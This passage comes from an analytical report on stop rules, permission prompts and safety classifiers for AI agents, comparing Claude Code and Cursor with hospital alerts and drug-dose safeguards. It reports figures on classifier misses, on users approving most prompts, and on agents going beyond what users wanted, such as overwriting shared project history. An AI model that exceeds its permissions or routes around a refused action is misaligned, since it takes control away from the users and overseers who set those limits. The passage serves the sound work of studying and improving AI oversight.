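| Delete a file | User confirms | Blocked if the loss is permanent and the file is older than the session | Destructive commands go to a person, after a check by a model |
| Send a payment | User confirms | No entry | Goes to a person above a set limit |
| Change a drug dose | User confirms "medical-care actions" | No entry | No entry |

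Claude Code's list has good rules for files. It distinguishes a file the agent recently made from one that already existed, and a named file from every file that matches a pattern. Some of these distinctions probably came from people who had lost work to a careless command.

The engineers don't know enough about drug doses to write this rule. Suppose a clinic's agent changes a patient's methotrexate from weekly to daily. Arthritis patients normally take this drug once a week, and daily doses can kill. The software can reverse the edit in a second, so the edit doesn't set off the trigger for irreversible actions, although nobody can reverse the harm to the patient. The tablets are cheap, so no spending limit applies. The agent may also be confident in the change, since people take most tablets daily, so a trigger for low confidence may not stop it either.

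Under OpenAI's guide, the agent would presumably stop, because changing a dose sounds like a medical-care action. But the guide doesn't define the term, so a developer would have to guess whether it includes ordering a repeat prescription or setting a reminder to take a tablet. The confirmation also comes from the user, who may be a patient who doesn't know the new dose is dangerous. The agent is supposed to explain the risk when it asks for confirmation, but that takes pharmacological knowledge that the rule doesn't provide.

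The missing rule is that a pharmacist must approve any change in how often a patient takes methotrexate. A pharmacist could state it in one sentence, and an engineer could then build it in an afternoon. The vague rule is still better than none, because it might also catch a dangerous change to a drug the pharmacist forgot to include.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

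Approving a prompt is much like overriding a hospital alert, and these rates are around the top of the range hospitals report. As in hospitals, a rate this high doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently read some requests. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does, though they may reject it because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

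An experiment by Anthropic gives a better idea of how many dangerous commands people approve. The company hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

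Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through, so using both instead of the classifier alone would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

This result probably makes people look less careful than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. A programmer whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

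Programmers have found their own ways to avoid too many prompts, as some hospital staff did with monitor alarms. Half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users' behaviour also changes with experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

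This is plausible, and it resembles the case of the air traffic controllers who could see the traffic for themselves. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow or doing too much. Watching also doesn't help with an action that takes a fraction of a second, such as a deletion, because it is finished before the user notices it.

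Claude also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, the largest group, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The classifier's misses and false alarms

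Auto mode uses the classifier in place of most prompts. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since the programmer can see and undo the changes there. The classifier checks other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision.

The classifier works in two steps. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the same action and may let it through. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

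| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also misses more dangerous ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If there are 10 for every 10,000 harmless ones, the second check lets through about one more of them, so it is worth having if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept when a miss means losing an afternoon's work, but much harder when it means deleting a customer database.

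The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate for similar actions could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The difficulty is working out what the user meant, which better knowledge of programming wouldn't fix. It is the same problem of connecting a rule to messy data that caused so much trouble in hospitals.

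False alarms do little harm here because a block doesn't end the task. The agent receives the classifier's objection and usually finds a safer way. The system alerts a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This works for code because there are often several ways to do a job. But a patient whose antibiotic is on hold can't wait for the software to try three alternatives, and an agent shouldn't look for another way to get a renewal that a rule has just refused.

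Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Earlier controls had blocked roughly 40% of actions at some of Cursor's business customers.

Results from real use also favour the classifier, though less clearly, because people chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Since the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

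Anthropic's engineers have also kept revising the rules. The list of actions that Claude Code blocks by default has grown over at least seven software versions, but some rules have become looser. Before version 2.1.203, an agent couldn't send changes straight to a project's main version. Later versions allow this in routine cases and check the content instead. Vendors of drug-interaction software rarely removed warnings, partly because the extra ones burdened doctors rather than the vendors. Anthropic's engineers run into needless blocks themselves, which gives them a reason to fix rules that block too much as well as rules that block too little. But Anthropic also sells the product, and customers like it better when it doesn't interrupt them, so outsiders should watch which rules the company loosens.

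### Rules that a model can read

The classifier's rules are instructions in English. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Before You Act* that language models can apply an organisation's written policies without anyone translating them into code. In principle, this removes the need for a knowledge engineer, and so the bottleneck that held up expert systems. The pharmacist can write the methotrexate rule, and the agent can follow it the same day.

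But a written instruction is weaker than a rule in software. Bandara and colleagues note that a model can give different verdicts on the same question in different runs. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, written instructions influence what the agent tries to do, while the surrounding software enforces the permission rules regardless of the model's output. Programmers can also set fixed rules that always bring up a prompt for a given action, and the software checks these rules before the classifier runs.

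Experts seem able to write plain-language rules quickly. Over 15 weeks in early 2024, nine mental health clinicians took part in 19 online workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers. They sorted example messages into categories, then drafted rules in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them. They kept wanting to see what a model would do with a rule, which the spreadsheet couldn't show.

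Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built PolicyPad, a tool for writing rules for AI models, and tested it with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law. The experts worked in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor that had a chatbot beside it. One task was about the model's tone and the other was about firm limits on its behaviour.

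In PolicyPad, an expert opens a realistic conversation and sees how a model answers under the current draft of the rules. If the answer is bad, the group can rewrite it together, and the software suggests a rule that would have produced the better version. This is close to what the pathologist in Sydney did, except that the result is a sentence that a model has to interpret. The experts accepted every suggested rule, though one said the suggestions weren't always "dead on". They rarely challenged each other, so some rules may have got in because nobody wanted to object.

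Feng and colleagues then checked how many of the rules were new, compared with the published principles of OpenAI and Anthropic and an earlier set from legal experts:

| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 77 | 55 |
| New rules | 40 (52%) | 10 (18%) |

Novelty is hard to measure. GPT-4.1 did the first sorting, and the two researchers who made the final decisions agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. New rules also aren't necessarily better. When groups rated each other's work, the rules from both tools had the same typical score, 4 out of 5.

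The experts' main additions included rules for when the model should hand over to a person. One mental health group let the model offer empathy and reassurance but wanted it to refer the user to a therapist once the conversation turned to treatments such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A group of lawyers wanted a handover whenever a user needs to share confidential information, because legal privilege might apply. The engineers' published principles had covered these hazards less specifically, and a programmer would be unlikely to think of privilege.

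But the experts didn't find out how often such rules are triggered. A great many people with a legal problem have confidential details to share, so the lawyers' rule could send nearly all of them away. Twenty-five minutes with five example conversations is enough to see that a rule has an effect, but not to count its misses and false alarms.

Feng and colleagues describe two related tools that other researchers built. Roleplay-doh turns experts' comments on a role-playing model into principles for it, and Policy Projector helps AI safety staff write if-then rules for moderating content. Experts' professional rules don't always carry over to an AI. Two groups of lawyers doubted that their code of conduct should apply to an AI, and one participant said that if it did, the model couldn't even begin to suggest answers.

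### The same rule on a different model

The groups tried out their rules on Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. Another model might not distinguish reassurance from treatment in the same way, and companies replace their models every few months.

ChatGPT's October 2025 update made it follow OpenAI's guides on suicide and self-harm more often, but OpenAI had trained it to do so. An update with some other purpose could make it follow them more or less often.

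In the Melbourne study of COVID-19 rules, agreement with the clinicians varied widely between models, and even between runs of the same prompt on one model. Testing a rule once on the old model and once on the new one is therefore not enough to tell whether switching models changed anything.

Triggers based on a model's confidence are especially fragile. In this invented example, a system handles 1,000 prescription renewals, of which 50 need a physician. It stops whenever its stated confidence is below 90%. The vendor then installs a model that is generally surer of itself:

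| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals stopped for low confidence | 200 | 60 |
| Of these, renewals that needed a physician | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |
| Missed hazards | 10 | 30 |

The threshold is still 90%, but misses have tripled. Physicians would probably be pleased with the update, because they get a quarter as many false alarms as before and don't see the other 30 patients.

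Words like "complex" have the same weakness. If a language model judges "clinical complexity" under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, switching to a new model could change which patients see a physician, even if nobody edits the agreement. A spending limit or a list of drugs that always need a physician works the same way with any model.

Many triggers depend on the model only in some cases. The rule about unusual bruising, for example, depends on it if the patient describes the bruises in her own words rather than ticking a box. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend that the model read the text and report facts, and that fixed rules decide what to do about them. The model has to quote the words that support each fact, and the software checks that the quotation is in the text. The software also records the model's confidence but doesn't rely on it.

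This check catches a model that invents a symptom but not one that overlooks the bruises, because then there is no quotation to check. Another of their designs helps with such omissions by asking several sources for a verdict, taking the strictest one and treating a missing answer as a reason for caution. However, each added source brings its own false alarms. Handschuh and colleagues also found that a model alone did at least as well as the combination on some tasks, so the extra parts aren't always worth building.

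### Rerunning old cases

Regression testing is the easiest way to find changes of this kind. Experts label a stored set of cases "stop" or "continue", and after each update engineers run the whole system on all of them and compare the results with the labels.

To build Cursor's set, Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of their colleagues' work and reduced it to 6,122 labelled actions. They added invented cases for dangers that rarely come up in normal use, such as an agent changing live customer data. When they changed the risk categories, they had to redo the labels, because otherwise they would have been testing the new policy against the old one. They also ran cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the policy's wording was usually too vague.

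Repeating test runs matters for safety as well as for wording. If a model wrongly lets a case through one time in ten, a single run will miss the error 90% of the time, while ten runs will reveal it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

A new model can also introduce serious errors while its total improves. Suppose physicians have labelled 300 cases "stop", and the old model stops 290 of them and the new one 292. The new model may have fixed eight old misses and added six new ones, with all six in patients who describe black stools in their own words. Handschuh and colleagues' software lists the cases that newly fail when someone changes a rule, and a test of a new model should do the same. A physician can then read the six cases in a few minutes and decide whether the update may go ahead.

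A labelled test set works well when expert time is scarce, because physicians label each case once and engineers can rerun the test as often as they like. Physicians need to review the labels only when the medicine or the policy changes. But the set contains only hazards that somebody has already thought of or met, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the system can handle kinds of patients who aren't in it.

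An easier precaution is to approve only specific models. Anthropic offers auto mode only with certain models and excludes older ones. A hospital could similarly refuse to run its stop rules on a model that hasn't passed the test.

US medical device law already has a procedure for planned changes. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. They can then make the changes in the plan without a new application each time. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for AI software includes a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The testing methods should include the results an update must achieve before release. The plans are voluntary, but a manufacturer without one may need a new application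 for any significant change.

A plan like this fits a sepsis model that a company retrains on new patients, because the company can describe the change in advance. It is less clear how it would fit a general language model from another supplier, whose next version may differ in ways that nobody can list beforehand. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot. If Utah wants Doctronic to pass a fixed set of cases before changing models, the state will have to put that in the agreement, along with who labels the cases and how many new misses are allowed.
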